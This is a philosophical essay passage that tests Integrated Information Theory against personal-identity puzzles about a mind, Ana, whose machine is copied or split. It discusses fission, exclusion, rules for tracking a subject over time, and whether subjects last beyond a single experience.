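Cases A and C are both symmetrical, because neither L nor R has any of Ana's old hardware in Case A, and each half has a share of it in Case C. We could break ties in Case C by requiring a survivor to have more than half of the old hardware, but then one extra component could decide whether Ana lived.

In Case B, people commonly favor the original because it has kept Ana's memories by running continuously, whereas somebody wrote them into the copy. If the technicians had only read and stored the machine's state, nobody would doubt that Ana was still there. If continuity of hardware matters at all, even as a tie-breaker, the original has the better claim to be Ana.

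Wiggins discusses a case in which the rivals are unequal in a different way. If one half of Brown's brain were much less capable than the other, he would call the better half Brown and compare the other to a cutting from a tree. That comparison suits Case B, since it is clear which plant is the old tree after someone takes a cutting. But Brown's better half has the stronger claim to be Brown because it functions better, and Ana's copy functions as well as the original. Only the original's history can give it a stronger claim to be Ana.

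People who think that psychological continuity is enough for identity, whatever causes it, have to call Case B a tie. If they also think that a tie means death, it follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, that copying someone's brain state would kill her even if it did her no physical harm. Ana would die even though her machine kept running undisturbed. That is a good reason to let hardware break the tie, though it might equally be a reason to doubt that a tie means death.

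How things seem to the two candidates doesn't support the preference for the original. The encyclopedia describes a machine that scans a person in one box and assembles a duplicate in another. Both wake up in identical-looking boxes after a moment's unconsciousness, and neither can tell whether she is the original. φ_s doesn't support the preference either, since both machines have the same value. The preference is therefore reasonable only if a mind's causal history affects whose mind it is.

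### Should a rival make a difference?

The claim that starting R makes no difference to whether L is Ana follows from the only-x-and-y rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* defines this roughly as the rule that if someone at one time is the same person as someone at another, this is true only in virtue of the intrinsic relation between those two. L's relation to Ana includes the copying and the match between their memories, but nothing that happens on R.

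Many defenders of psychological continuity avoid the contradiction by adding a non-branching clause. On this view, L is Ana only if L is psychologically continuous with her and nobody else is. The clause isn't circular, because we can count the candidates at noon without knowing who they used to be. IIT could supply the count. But the clause breaks the only-x-and-y rule, since L can fail to be Ana just because R exists.

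To see how strange this is, suppose that technicians start L in Oslo at noon and R in Lima at one o'clock. At half past twelve L is the only candidate, so she seems to be Ana. Perhaps Ana stops existing in Oslo when R starts, although the woman on L is in the middle of a sentence and notices nothing. Or perhaps L was never Ana, in which case who was in Oslo at half past twelve depended on something that hadn't happened yet. The Internet Encyclopedia gives another example. If a surgeon transplanted one of your hemispheres into someone else while you were unconscious and took you home before you woke up, the surgeon would have killed you, and the person who woke up in your home wouldn't notice.

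A "closest continuer" clause, which counts the best candidate as the same person, also breaks the rule. Under this clause, Ana is the original in Case B. But if the original had failed during the copying, she would have been the copy, even though the copy itself would be no different.

We can keep the rule if we say that Ana doesn't survive as L, even when L is alone. Williams argues this way about copied memories, and Wiggins does so about half-brains. Even if surgeons destroy one half, Wiggins doubts that the person with the other half is strictly Brown, because that half goes through much the same thing whether or not the other is destroyed. He adds that we shouldn't have to know what happened to one half to say who has the other. But if this reasoning extends from transplants to a brain that stays in its own skull, patients who lose a hemisphere don't survive the operation, which is very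 hard to believe.

Williams has a related difficulty, since a human body could conceivably split like an amoeba. He replies that anyone who traced the body's history would discover the split, whereas tracing similar memories need not reveal a second claimant. His reply explains how we would learn about a second claimant, but not why having one should matter.

The Internet Encyclopedia calls the rule desirable but not sacrosanct, which seems fair, since many facts about people depend on distant events. An accident on another continent can make a woman a widow, and this isn't mysterious, because she herself need not change. Ceasing to exist, however, is supposed to be a much bigger change.

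### Rivals within a single moment

IIT breaks a similar rule when it counts subjects at one moment. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it. (He discusses an earlier version of the theory, but the argument carries over to φ_s.)

If a system S is part of a larger complex T, exclusion implies that S is not conscious, because the two overlap. Suppose S*, an exact physical duplicate of S, is attached to simple devices that send it the same signals, at the same times, that S gets from the rest of T. Nothing that overlaps S* has a higher φ_s, so S* is conscious. S and S* are physically alike and go through the same states in response to the same inputs, yet only S* is conscious.

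In Ana's Case C, for example, her left half is only part of a subject before the cut. Suppose the technicians replace the link with a player that feeds the left half the same signals the right half would have sent. The player receives no signals back, so, like Ana's camera, it can't be part of a complex with her. The left half is now a subject, even though it carries on exactly as it would have with the link in place.

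Following David Lewis, Blackmon counts a property as intrinsic only if every physical duplicate of a thing with that property also has it. Your blood type meets this condition, but your weight doesn't, because a duplicate of you would weigh less on the moon. Under exclusion, consciousness is more like being the tallest person in a room, which you can stop being when someone else walks in. Most people would expect it to be intrinsic, like blood type. Blackmon adds that neuroscientists could end your consciousness by building a more integrated system around the relevant part of your brain, even if that part kept working as before. If you know that you are conscious and that IIT is true, you can infer without looking that you are not part of such a system.

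Blackmon reports two replies. Tononi defended exclusion in 2015 by appealing to Occam's razor, arguing that it is simpler to posit one maximally irreducible structure than many overlapping ones that would make no further difference. Blackmon answers that the theory posits fewer subjects but has to recognize two kinds of physically identical things, conscious and unconscious. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that IIT should deny that more fundamental properties constitute consciousness, so that consciousness needn't be constituted by anything outside the system. But S would still lack an experience that its duplicate has.

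IIT's defenders have a better reply, though it concedes Blackmon's main point. IIT's own requirement of intrinsicality doesn't imply that duplicates must match. Defenders can accept that consciousness is extrinsic in Lewis's sense and add that S isn't a subject in its own right while it belongs to T. Tononi already accepts that a system's integrated information varies with background conditions, so it isn't fully independent of the system's surroundings. This reply is consistent, but it leaves S and S* as different as Blackmon says they are.

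Exclusion is therefore like the clauses about rivals in fission in some ways. Picking the group with the highest φ_s resembles picking the closest continuer. When two overlapping groups tie for the highest value, Marshall and colleagues discard both, much as a non-branching clause discards both L and R. Someone who accepts exclusion can't reject a non-branching clause merely because it makes identity depend on whether a rival exists.

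The resemblance has limits, though. Exclusion never compares L with R, because they share no units. It also compares systems at a single moment, so the result in Oslo doesn't depend on what later happens in Lima. The surroundings of S and S* differ physically, since S and the rest of T act on each other, whereas R need have no connection with L. In one respect exclusion is more drastic, because it determines whether S has any experience, while a non-branching clause affects only whether L is Ana, not what she experiences.

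Blackmon would drop exclusion and let conscious systems overlap. He cites the Wada test, in which doctors anesthetize one hemisphere at a time before surgery to locate language and memory. One patient recalled that with the left side anesthetized, every word felt as if it were on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon argues that whatever part of the brain noticed this loss must have been conscious beforehand, as part of a larger conscious system. In Case C, this would mean that Ana's two halves were already subjects before the cut. Each would survive it, and only the whole would end. Dropping exclusion wouldn't help in Case A, where L and R are new machines.

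We can explain the Wada reports without accepting overlap. A hemisphere can store traces of an experience that the whole brain had, without having been a subject itself. Tononi also allows a complex to move within the cortex, so a supporter of IIT could say that one subject shrinks into the waking hemisphere and expands again when the drug wears off. Blackmon calls this idea "follow the survivor". It identifies the earlier subject with a later one, which works for the Wada test because only one hemisphere is awake at a time, but in Case C there are two survivors after technicians cut the link.

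## Why counting subjects does not say who becomes whom

We can prove that the number of subjects in Case C doesn't determine which of the two survivors, if either, is Ana. IIT also describes each survivor's exact units and the structure of its experience, but the rules that someone might build from these details to identify Ana fail as well.

### Four histories that fit the same count

Let a be the subject on Ana's machine just before the split in Case A, and let b and c be the subjects on L and R just after it. The search for complexes gives one set for each moment:

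- Before: {a}, with φ_s(a) = 10
- After: {b, c}, with φ_s(b) = φ_s(c) = 10

A claim about who becomes whom links a to members of the later set. There are two possible links, from a to b and from a to c, and each either holds or doesn't. That makes four possible histories:

1. a becomes b, and c is new.
2. a becomes c, and b is new.
3. a becomes both b and c.
4. a becomes neither, so a ends and both b and c are new.

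A theorist needs only the state of the units and their table of probabilities to run the search. Both are the same in all four histories, so everything she calculates from them is too, including the sets, the φ_s values and the cause-effect structures. The results therefore give her no evidence for one history over another.

If "becomes" means strict identity, the third history is impossible, because one thing can't be identical to two. The count helps rule it out, since it is IIT's reason for treating b and c as two subjects. But three histories remain, including the one in which the earlier subject ends.

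The proof also works without a split. Suppose the set is {a} at one moment and {b} at the next, as it would be for one person in ordinary life. These sets fit a history in which one subject carried on, but also one in which a subject ended and another began. In general, m subjects before and n subjects after allow 2^(mn) patterns of links. We draw the link without thinking when there is one subject before and one after, but when there are two candidates we have to explain why we drew it where we did.

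This elementary result would hold for any theory that only lists what exists at each moment. A census that recorded everyone's height and weight but not their names would have the same limitation.

One item on the theorist's list does seem to point forward in time. Each complex has an effect state, so perhaps Ana becomes whichever subject is in the state that a specifies as its effect. But a's effect state is a state of a's own units. In Case A, the technicians destroy those units, and neither L nor R contains any of them. In Case B, the effect state concerns only the original machine, and it is the state that the current one most strongly selects, whether or not the machine goes on to reach it. (IIT also has a separate analysis of which events actually caused which, but the search for complexes doesn't use it.)

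### Stretching exclusion over time

Both b and c pass the exclusion postulate's test. The postulate can't be used to choose between them because it only compares candidates that share units, and b and c share none.

Someone could try to create a competition by applying exclusion to whole histories. The history "a, then b" overlaps with the history "a, then c" because both contain a. If only the better of two overlapping histories can be real, Ana has at most one successor. This rule amounts to a non-branching clause stated in IIT's vocabulary. In Case A the two histories tie, and if we treat ties as Marshall and colleagues do, we discard both.

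However, φ_s is a score for a set of units in its current state, and nobody has defined it for a history. The proposal also fits badly with Tononi and Boly's view that an experience is a structure that exists "here and now", not a process, which they sum up as "being is not happening". The structure is constantly renewed, but they don't treat the series of renewals as a further thing that could have its own φ_s.

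IIT does join different moments in one way, through its choice of time step. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which reinterprets IIT as a way to pick out agents, raises the problem of identity over time. It notes that one publication on IIT gives no criterion for which earlier and later patterns belong to the same extended pattern. But it adds that grouping several short steps into one longer step creates structures that extend through time, which could be seen as a solution.

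If so, the solution covers very little time. Tononi and Boly suggest that one step for the human brain might last about 30 milliseconds. Grouping can connect the start of a step to its end, but it doesn't connect one step to the next, let alone Ana today to anyone tomorrow.

### What happens to the "I" when a complex divides

Few writers have asked how IIT's complexes relate to a self that lasts. The philosopher Woźniak does so in *“I” and “Me”* (2018), using a distinction from the psychologist William James. The "Me" is everything in a person's experience that seems to be about them, such as the sight of their own face. The "I" is whoever or whatever has the experience. When technicians switch on L and R, both have the same "Me", since both remember Ana's childhood as their own, but Ana's question is about the "I".

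Woźniak asks what IIT implies about the "I". The prediction that the main complex may split in split-brain patients doesn't trouble him much, because it is plausible that such a patient has two selves. He is more troubled by the prediction about drivers on autopilot. If correct, it means that complexes divide and merge within minutes or seconds in healthy people, and he writes that IIT does not explain how these complexes relate to the "I".

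Woźniak concludes that, under IIT, an "I" lasts only as long as a given complex, or perhaps for just a few seconds. He rejects the alternative, that a single "I" is present in all the complexes in a brain at once, because he thinks it leads to a contradiction. The driver's "I" would experience both the road and the conversation. But under IIT, the subject of one complex is unaware of what the other experiences, so the same "I" would be the subject of both experiences and also of only one. His conclusion is far from the usual idea that a subject lasts a lifetime, but he thinks strong enough evidence for IIT could show that idea to be wrong.

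His argument against a shared "I" is incomplete. Parfit's exam-taker has two experiences that he doesn't have together, and both can be his without contradiction. The argument works only if the "I" is a subject in IIT's sense, because IIT assigns one subject to each complex. Someone could still say that the driver is one person with two subjects during the conversation, but IIT doesn't describe such a person.

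If an "I" instead lasts as long as a given complex, we need to know how long a complex lasts. When technicians cut the link in Case C, the old complex might end, or it might shrink into one of the halves. We can't say which, because IIT has no rule for whether a complex now is the same one that existed a moment ago. Only the view that an "I" lasts no longer than a single experience avoids this problem, because such a subject doesn't need to be tracked over time.

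### A self that stays and a self that jumps

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, ask which successor the self follows when a main complex splits into two, which is almost word for word Ana's question. They leave the answer to IIT's theorists but mention a proposal for handling ties, which is to pass over the tied complexes and take the next largest. This would be an odd way to resolve Case A, because it would pass over L and R and make Ana some trivial complex elsewhere in the laboratory.

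Most of their paper is about a main complex that moves around inside one brain. They begin with the binding problem, the question of why many small pieces of information, such as the parts of a visual scene, appear together in one experience. In their reading, IIT's solution is that the complex exists as a single thing and its units no longer exist separately. But the complex can change a great deal from one moment to the next. Its borders can shift even if every neuron and connection stays in place, because φ_s also depends on which neurons are firing.

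To describe these shifts, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson represent the brain as a network in which arrows show direct causal influence. They then measure how far the main complex moves from one time step to the next:

p = the smallest d(u, v), for any unit u in the earlier main complex and any unit v in the later one

Here d(u, v) is the number of arrows on the shortest route from u to v. A row of five units, each linked in both directions to its neighbors, is enough to show the possibilities. Suppose the earlier main complex consists of units 1 and 2.

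| Later main complex | Path distance | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units 2 and 3 | 0, because they share unit 2 | The self stays, and its experience changes |
| Units 3 and 4 | 1, because unit 2 has an arrow to unit 3 | The self moves next door, as a fire spreads to new ground while it burns out behind |
| Units 4 and 5 | 2, because unit 3 lies between | Unclear |

They find a distance of 0 easy to interpret. If the complex gains a unit, the person might feel their awareness expand, and if it keeps only one of its old units, they might feel a sharp shift of attention. A distance of 1 is a little less intuitive. A distance of 2 or more creates a dilemma, because the later main complex shares no units with the earlier one and doesn't touch it.

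Perhaps the self stays where it was, in what is now a smaller complex, and a new self appears in the new main complex. This is consistent with IIT, which requires a person's experience to correspond to some complex, though that complex need not be the largest in the brain. It would be inconvenient for researchers, who usually rule out large parts of the brain by assuming that the subject who answers their questions is the main complex. On this view, that subject might be the second largest complex or an even smaller one.

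The self might instead jump to the new main complex without passing through the space between. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson consider three explanations for such a jump. The self might be non-physical, but then IIT would need to explain how non-physical things interact with physical ones. It might depend on quantum effects, but then it would have to be extremely small or have some remarkable protection, while IIT usually treats neurons as the units. Or the jump might be an illusion caused by using long time steps, and on a finer scale the self would make many short moves between neighboring units. This third explanation is the least exotic, but someone would have to work out the mathematics.

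I think a jump is a problem only if the self has to be carried from place to place. Brazil's capital moved from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960 without passing through the towns in between, and we can explain that without quantum physics. If being Ana depends on how later subjects relate to an earlier one, that relation can hold across a gap. But we would still have to say which relation it is, so we would still need the missing rule for who becomes whom.

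Path distance doesn't supply that rule. In Case B, it favors Ana's original machine, which is at a distance of 0 from itself, over the copy. In Case A, L and R are equally far from the old machine. In Case C, both halves are at a distance of 0, so each looks like a clear case of a self that stays. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that the main complexes in a healthy human brain may always overlap from one moment to the next, in which case their dilemma would never arise in practice. But overlap doesn't decide between the halves after a split, because both overlap with the whole.

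### Five options for the moving complex

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson end with five options for IIT. The last column below applies each of them to Case C, which they don't discuss.

| Option | Main cost | Who Ana becomes in Case C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old self stays put, and the new main complex is someone else | The subject who reports may not be the largest in the brain | No answer: both halves are on the old ground |
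| The self jumps to the new main complex | Someone has to reconcile the jump with physics | No answer: the halves tie for the highest φ_s |
| Selves do not persist | The impression of persisting is an illusion that needs explaining | Neither half |
| Complexes are not selves in IIT's sense; they might be tools for analysis or patterns, or several might share one self | Conscious subjects seem to lose the power to cause anything | Possibly both halves, if they share one self |
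| One unit can hold a whole experience, so nothing needs binding | Experience seems far too complex for this | Whichever half contains the unit |

The fourth option is hard for IIT to accept because the theory relies so heavily on causal power. If neurons still exist and act in their own right, they already account for everything the brain does, leaving nothing for the conscious subject to cause. Tononi and Boly hold instead that people, not their neurons, cause their actions. For the same reason, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson argue that IIT can't easily drop exclusion, which makes the complex one thing rather than many.

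The fifth option gives Case C a definite but arbitrary answer. If Ana's whole experience were in a single component on the left side of her machine, she would be the left half, even though the right half would remember her life just as well. There is also little evidence for such a component. Neuroscientists generally think that conscious information is spread over many parts of the brain, and the basic units of physics seem too simple to hold much of it.

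Percy and Gómez-Emilsson expect IIT's supporters to prefer one of the first three options. They report that the theorists they spoke to at conferences in 2024 didn't all agree on which, and that some may not have thought through what each implies. Only the third gives an answer in Case C, and it requires abandoning the idea that selves persist over time.

They also point out that while a physical change is still spreading, it isn't obvious which complexes exist. Even light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimeters, which is far shorter than a plausible step of human experience but far longer than the smallest steps in which IIT supposes that matter changes. The same problem arises for the cut in Case C. IIT gives a count of subjects for the step before and the step after, but it has no worked-out account of the transition, so we can't settle the matter by following one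 subject as it turns into two.

### Four rules for tracking Ana

IIT implies that digital computers do not support a subject, and Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply this conclusion to simulated brains. It covers R in Case D, but it does not settle who Ana would be on hardware that did support a subject.

A supporter of IIT could still try to build a rule from what the theory does provide, which is units, φ_s values and cause-effect structures. There are four obvious candidates:

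| Ana is the later complex that has... | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exactly the same units | Neither | The original | Neither |
| at least one of the same units | Neither | The original | Both halves |
| the highest φ_s | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| the same cause-effect structure | Both, for an instant | The copy, for an instant | Neither |

#### The same units

This rule seems to handle Case B well, but it is much too strict for ordinary life. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* that the patches of matter that support consciousness typically change all the time, because φ_s changes with the brain's activity. If a single neuron drops out of your main complex, the rule implies that you have been replaced. So even in Case B, the rule may pick out the original only for a moment.

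It also gives units a role that IIT doesn't allow. Tononi and Boly hold that while a person is conscious, the neurons in their main complex don't also exist as neurons. Experimenters can observe and manipulate them, but only the subject exists in its own right. If that is correct, it would be strange for the subject's survival to depend on whether its neurons remain the same ones. The units might also change size, since the grouping with the highest φ_s could be single components at one moment and clusters of them at the next.

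#### At least one of the same units

We can allow for drift by requiring only some overlap, which amounts to a path distance of 0. But overlap, unlike identity, isn't transitive. If the main complex in the row of five units consists first of units 1 and 2, then of 2 and 3, then of 3 and 4, each complex shares a unit with the next, but the first and last share none. The usual repair is to require a chain of overlapping complexes instead of direct overlap.

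The repaired rule still gives two answers in Case C, since each half overlaps with the whole. It gives far more than two every night if, as Tononi and Boly think, the main complex disintegrates into a multitude of tiny ones in dreamless sleep. Each tiny complex contains at least one unit from the earlier complex, so by this rule each is the person who fell asleep. The rule could select the fragment with the most old units, but in Case C the halves have equal numbers.

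#### The highest φ_s

IIT's own literature offers some support for this rule. In a passage that Woźniak quotes, Tononi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the complex behind a person's day-to-day stream of consciousness should be the one with the highest integrated information. Their claim was about which complex in a brain is the person's at a given time. As a rule for splits, it gives a tie in all three cases. The tie is especially hard to accept in Case B, because Ana's own machine is still running as before.

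Small differences between the machines would break the ties, but not sensibly. Suppose L has a φ_s of 10 and R has 10.1, so Ana is on R. A minute later the mind on R sees something dull and R's φ_s drops to 9.9. Ana is now on L, although nothing has passed between the machines and neither mind has noticed the switch.

The rule also doesn't specify which complexes to compare. If we compare every complex in the world, everyone alive becomes whichever subject has the highest φ_s. To prevent this, we have to limit the comparison to Ana's successors, but we wanted the rule to identify them. Because a single unit can have a higher φ_s than a ring of five, a split could also leave Ana as a single unit. Using Φ would avoid that result, but L and R tie on Φ as well.

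#### The same cause-effect structure

This rule implies that nobody survives a change in experience, such as hearing a door slam, though it may look like the most natural of the four because IIT identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure. When technicians start L and R in Case A, each has exactly the structure that Ana's machine had when they read its state, so the rule makes both of them Ana. An instant later their states change, and under the rule neither is Ana any longer.

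In Case B, the result is the reverse of what we would expect. The copy matches Ana as she was when the technicians read her machine, but the original does not, because it has moved on to other states by the time they start the copy. In Case C, neither half matches. Each half of Ana's machine has her memories and character, but it must support a different structure from the whole because it has fewer units to contribute distinctions.

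Similarity of structure would not identify a person, because it would track what kind of experience someone is having rather than who is having it. Tononi and Boly expect similar experiences to correspond to similar structures. Ana's structure while she looks at a blank wall may therefore be closer to that of a stranger looking at a blank wall than to her own at a concert.

Even a perfect structural match is only qualitative identity. If having the same structure were enough to be the same subject, there would be only one subject on L and R when they start, but by IIT's count there are two.

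Someone might reply that L and R should count as one subject. In a note, Tononi and Boly appeal to the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that two things with all the same properties are one thing. They use it to argue that a single unit can't support two subjects. Whether it applies to L and R depends on which properties count. If they include which units support the subject, L and R differ and the principle doesn't apply. If only the structure counts, L and R host one subject between them, which conflicts with the search for complexes. This would also only postpone Ana's problem, because there would be two structures as soon as the machines received different inputs, and the one subject would split a moment after the technicians started them.

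### Why combining the rules doesn't help

These rules might work better together. For instance, we could require a chain of shared units and then use φ_s to choose between rivals. This gives the original in Case B, which is what most people want, but it can't resolve Case C.

Suppose the two halves of Ana's machine are exact mirror images, in the same state and with the same connections. Anything a theorist can calculate about one half is then also true of the other. Unless a rule arbitrarily picks one half, it must give the same result for both. If becoming someone means being identical to them, Ana can't be both, so under such a rule either she is neither or there is no answer.

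It may be right that Ana survives as neither half when both work. But that rule needs a non-branching clause if she would have survived as the left half had the right one failed. The search for complexes can establish that there is a rival, but it doesn't imply that a rival affects who she is.

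## Whether a subject lasts beyond a single experience

One possible answer to Ana's question in Case C is that no subject outlasts a single experience. If so, neither half of her machine hosts the subject who was there before the cut, but that subject would have been gone a fraction of a second later even without the cut. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson list this view among IIT's options. IIT's implications about time make it seem the natural choice, although the most obvious argument for it fails.

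### How one state can contain a melody

Someone who hears the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony hears the fourth note arrive while the first three are still slipping away. If IIT is right, this doesn't require a listener who lasts at least as long as the four notes, although it seems to.

*Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) divides the felt present into "moments", which can be as short as an instant or as long as the whole present. Each moment points away from the now and toward the "then", the far edge of what the subject still experiences. Moments also overlap in an ordered way. A short moment can lie at the earlier or later end of a longer one. Two neighboring moments can overlap in a stretch that is itself a moment, and together they make up a longer moment. Comolatti and colleagues argue that these properties are enough to make time feel as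 though it flows.

They then look for a substrate whose cause-effect structure has the same properties. Their model is a row of seven on-off units, each of which acts strongly on one neighbor and weakly on the other, so the cause and effect of a group of units cover different sets of units. For example, the third to sixth units together have their cause in the fourth to sixth and their effect in the third to fifth. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 contribute distinctions to the structure. Nearly a third of these distinctions come from groups of adjacent units, and those distinctions relate to one another as moments do.

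A second row, outside the complex, feeds sounds to the first. A sound activates the unit at the "now" end, and the activity passes along the row, so the state of the row at any time is a record of recent sounds. If each state takes about 30 milliseconds, seven units can record about 210 milliseconds. Tononi and Boly suggest that one state of a human brain could support a felt present of a second or more. At the same rate, recording one second would take about 33 units.

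The whole experience of the four notes can therefore exist within one 30-millisecond state. Nothing in it moves, and the flow is the way the parts of the structure relate to one another.

This is still a conjecture about the brain. Nobody knows where such rows are, though the auditory cortex is a candidate. If the conjecture is right, artificially activating units at the far end of a row should make a person perceive a stimulus as having happened earlier, and a longer row should support a longer felt present. But neither prediction tests whether the subject persists, because the structure would feel the same either way.

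Suppose that in Case A Ana is listening to Beethoven when the technicians read her machine. They copy the record of the notes along with the rest of her state, so L and R both start with an experience of four notes in order, the first three receding. Neither machine has ever received a sound, but the subject on L has as strong an impression of having been present for the first note as Ana would have had. If this account is right, felt flow is no evidence that whoever hears the last note also heard the first.

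### Subjects who last a moment

The philosopher Galen Strawson reached a similar view by introspection. In "The Sense of the Self" (*London Review of Books*, 1996), he writes that when he is alone and thinking, his consciousness seems to keep restarting after moments of blankness. He thinks unbroken stretches of experience last a few seconds at most. He feels continuous as an embodied human being, but as a mental subject he feels "continually new". One January he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March, even though he had no sense that the self who was worrying would be the one giving it. He attributed the anxiety to an instinct for self-preservation that doesn't depend on believing the two selves are the same.

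Strawson writes that at any given time there is a self "as real as a stone". RSA's *I do exist but not for long* (2009) quotes him as fully endorsing the conventional view that, considered as a whole human being, he is a single subject with long-term continuity. In *The I in Me*, a review of Strawson's work in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel points out that even hearing a word takes time, and that Strawson allows his short-lived selves to last as long as that sort of unity does.

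Introspection is weak evidence about whether a subject lasts, as Strawson partly concedes. Looking for breaks in experience might create the ones he notices, and he says we can't settle this because we would have to observe our experience while it was unobserved. Other people report a smoother stream of experience. Still, his report shows that someone can have a vivid sense of self without feeling that the self lasts, which was his main point.

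IIT leads to short-lived subjects for different reasons than Strawson's, and its subjects are briefer. For Strawson, two unbroken seconds of experience could belong to one self. If each state lasts 30 milliseconds, those two seconds contain about 67 successive states, even if no break is felt between them.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson call the general view "empty individualism". In a nineteenth-century version that Woźniak quotes, William James wrote that a "passing subjective Thought" knows the "Me". Pollock (2020) makes the more modest claim that describing someone as a series of momentary persons is just as accurate as describing them as one persisting person. If Pollock is right, neither description is uniquely correct, and whether Ana survives even an ordinary afternoon is an empty question.

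### Does exclusion rule out a longer life?

The exclusion postulate seems to provide an argument for momentary subjects, because it selects an update length as well as a set of units:

1. On a given set of units, only one update length can belong to a subject.
2. On Ana's machine, that length is 30 milliseconds.
3. A subject who lasted an hour on the same units would have a different length.
4. So no subject on Ana's machine lasts an hour.

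The third step wrongly treats the length of an update as the length of a subject's life. A clock that ticks once a second can run for years. Exclusion rules out a single experience that takes an hour and shares its units with 120,000 shorter ones, but it doesn't rule out a subject who has 120,000 experiences one after another, because her update length is 30 milliseconds throughout. IIT's calculations already depend on something lasting in this way, since the table of probabilities describes the same units at one step and the next.

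A better argument works without exclusion. If the subject is nothing more than the experience, the subject can't outlast the experience, which is a structure that changes whenever the units' state changes.

Tononi and Boly's wording is ambiguous about whether a subject lasts beyond a single experience. They call what exists a structure that is "constantly renewed", which could mean one thing that keeps changing or a series of new things. When discussing how people make decisions, they write that the state of "my main complex" changes, and that what then exists is "another" structure. The word "my" suggests an owner who is present for both structures. They also need such an owner for people to be responsible for what they did years ago.

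IIT's supporters haven't settled where one experience stops and the next begins, either. *In search of lost time* (Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, 2022) quotes a 2015 footnote in which Tononi and Koch suggest that successive experiences should occupy separate stretches of time when they use overlapping sets of mechanisms. The stream of consciousness would then be a series of snapshots, each containing its own motion. But Comolatti and colleagues write that a new structure would in principle arise at every tick of clock time, which they suggest might last a picosecond. If each structure also depends on a state that takes 30 milliseconds, about 30 billion overlapping windows begin within that time.

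Comolatti and colleagues point out that neighboring structures would be identical or almost identical. Even so, exclusion is supposed to prevent more than one subject from using the same units at the same time. The snapshot version avoids this overlap, but then we need a reason why the snapshots begin when they do and not ten milliseconds later. So IIT gives a count of subjects at a moment, but it's unclear how many momentary subjects there are in a second.

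### A person as a series of subjects

Someone who accepts momentary subjects can still believe in people who live for eighty years. She can say that a person is a series of subjects, as a week is a series of days, rather than an additional subject alongside them. Exclusion allows this because a series has no φ_s of its own.

Such a person might fit Tononi and Boly's category of an "extrinsic entity", which holds together well but exists only for an observer, like a mountain, a table or a human body. But they hold that only what exists for itself exists absolutely. Ana the person would exist in roughly the way a mountain does, and only the brief subjects in her life would exist for themselves, so one subject would accept a job and another would turn up for work. This view is strange but consistent, and Strawson seems to accept something like it.

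The momentary-subject view also leaves part of Ana's question unanswered. In Case C, it implies that neither half hosts the earlier subject, but not whether either half is the same person as before the cut. One series of subjects leads up to the cut and two lead away, so we need a rule for which later subjects belong with the earlier ones. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that accounts of this kind typically need a non-branching clause, and that it is far from obvious what form the clause should take.

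### Streams that overlap

In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, the philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne agree with Locke's followers that a person's persistence depends on the mind, but they think it requires continuity of experience rather than continuity of memory and character.

Dainton and Bayne begin with a puzzle due to Bernard Williams. Suppose a machine will exchange the memories and characters of two people. Many of us would say that each will wake up in the other's body. Now suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories with somebody else's. You would probably be terrified, as though you expected to feel the pain yourself. Yet both could describe the same procedure. Dainton and Bayne think the puzzle loses its force once we separate psychological continuity from continuity of experience. If your stream of experience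 continues while your memories are wiped, you have good reason to be afraid.

Dainton argues in *The Phenomenal Self* that we can easily imagine surviving even the most dramatic psychological changes as long as our stream of consciousness continues, and that it is hard to imagine the stream continuing without us. He and Bayne say that a few basic bodily feelings would be enough for us to survive. Gottlieb (2021) objects in *Persistence Without Personhood* that being a subject of experience isn't enough to be a person, so continuity of experience can't be enough to survive as the same person. If technicians reduced Ana to a faint feeling of warmth, the same subject might still be there, but it would be odd to say that the same person was.

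To use this idea, we need to know what makes two experiences part of one stream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* describes three positions. Some philosophers think that consciousness is momentary and that we are not directly aware of change. Others agree that it is momentary but think that we are aware of change. A third group, including Dainton, thinks that consciousness itself extends through time. On his model, when you hear the notes do, re and mi, one experience covers do and re, the next covers re and mi, and the same hearing of re is part of both. A chain of such shared parts could connect experiences at the beginning and end of an hour.

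It's doubtful that successive experiences can overlap in this way if IIT is right. In Comolatti and colleagues' model, the unit at the "now" end registers re when it arrives, but by the time mi arrives, the trace of re has moved along the row. Hearing re as the current note and hearing it as the previous one therefore depend on different units in different states, so they are separate events, though they may be very similar.

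A more general obstacle is that the relations that bind an experience together in IIT hold within one structure. Comolatti and colleagues say it is unclear what it would mean for parts of an experience to overlap physically across clock time. The picosecond windows don't remove this obstacle. Two of them may share most of a 30-millisecond period, but each gives rise to a complete structure, and nothing in the theory makes a piece of one structure also a piece of the other.

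Singhal and colleagues regard this as a defect in IIT. If experiences are separate snapshots, they argue, continuity is an illusion, and the theory fails to match a feature of experience it was supposed to explain. For example, when three beats are separated by bursts of noise, we hear the beats as a sequence, but a row of snapshots would alternate between beat and noise. They call for IIT to add an axiom about time. *Taking Time Seriously in Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* also calls for one, and uses Alfred North Whitehead's process philosophy to rethink exclusion.

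The later work of Comolatti and colleagues can account for the three beats, at least if they all fit into one felt present. Tononi and Boly would resist the new axiom, because they don't think every experience has to flow or change. The broader complaint is harder to judge. Nobody can introspect the join between two experiences, because that would take a single experience that included both sides. Any impression of continuity is therefore a feature of a single experience, and IIT may well account for it. But Dainton's view requires the joins to be real, and an impression of continuity doesn't show that they are.

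A supporter of IIT who likes the stream view could replace overlap with a weaker condition: two experiences belong to one stream if the first causes the second and they are very similar. But experiences in a stream would then no longer have to share parts, and sharing parts was supposed to make a stream more than a series.

### Sleep, silence and a power cut

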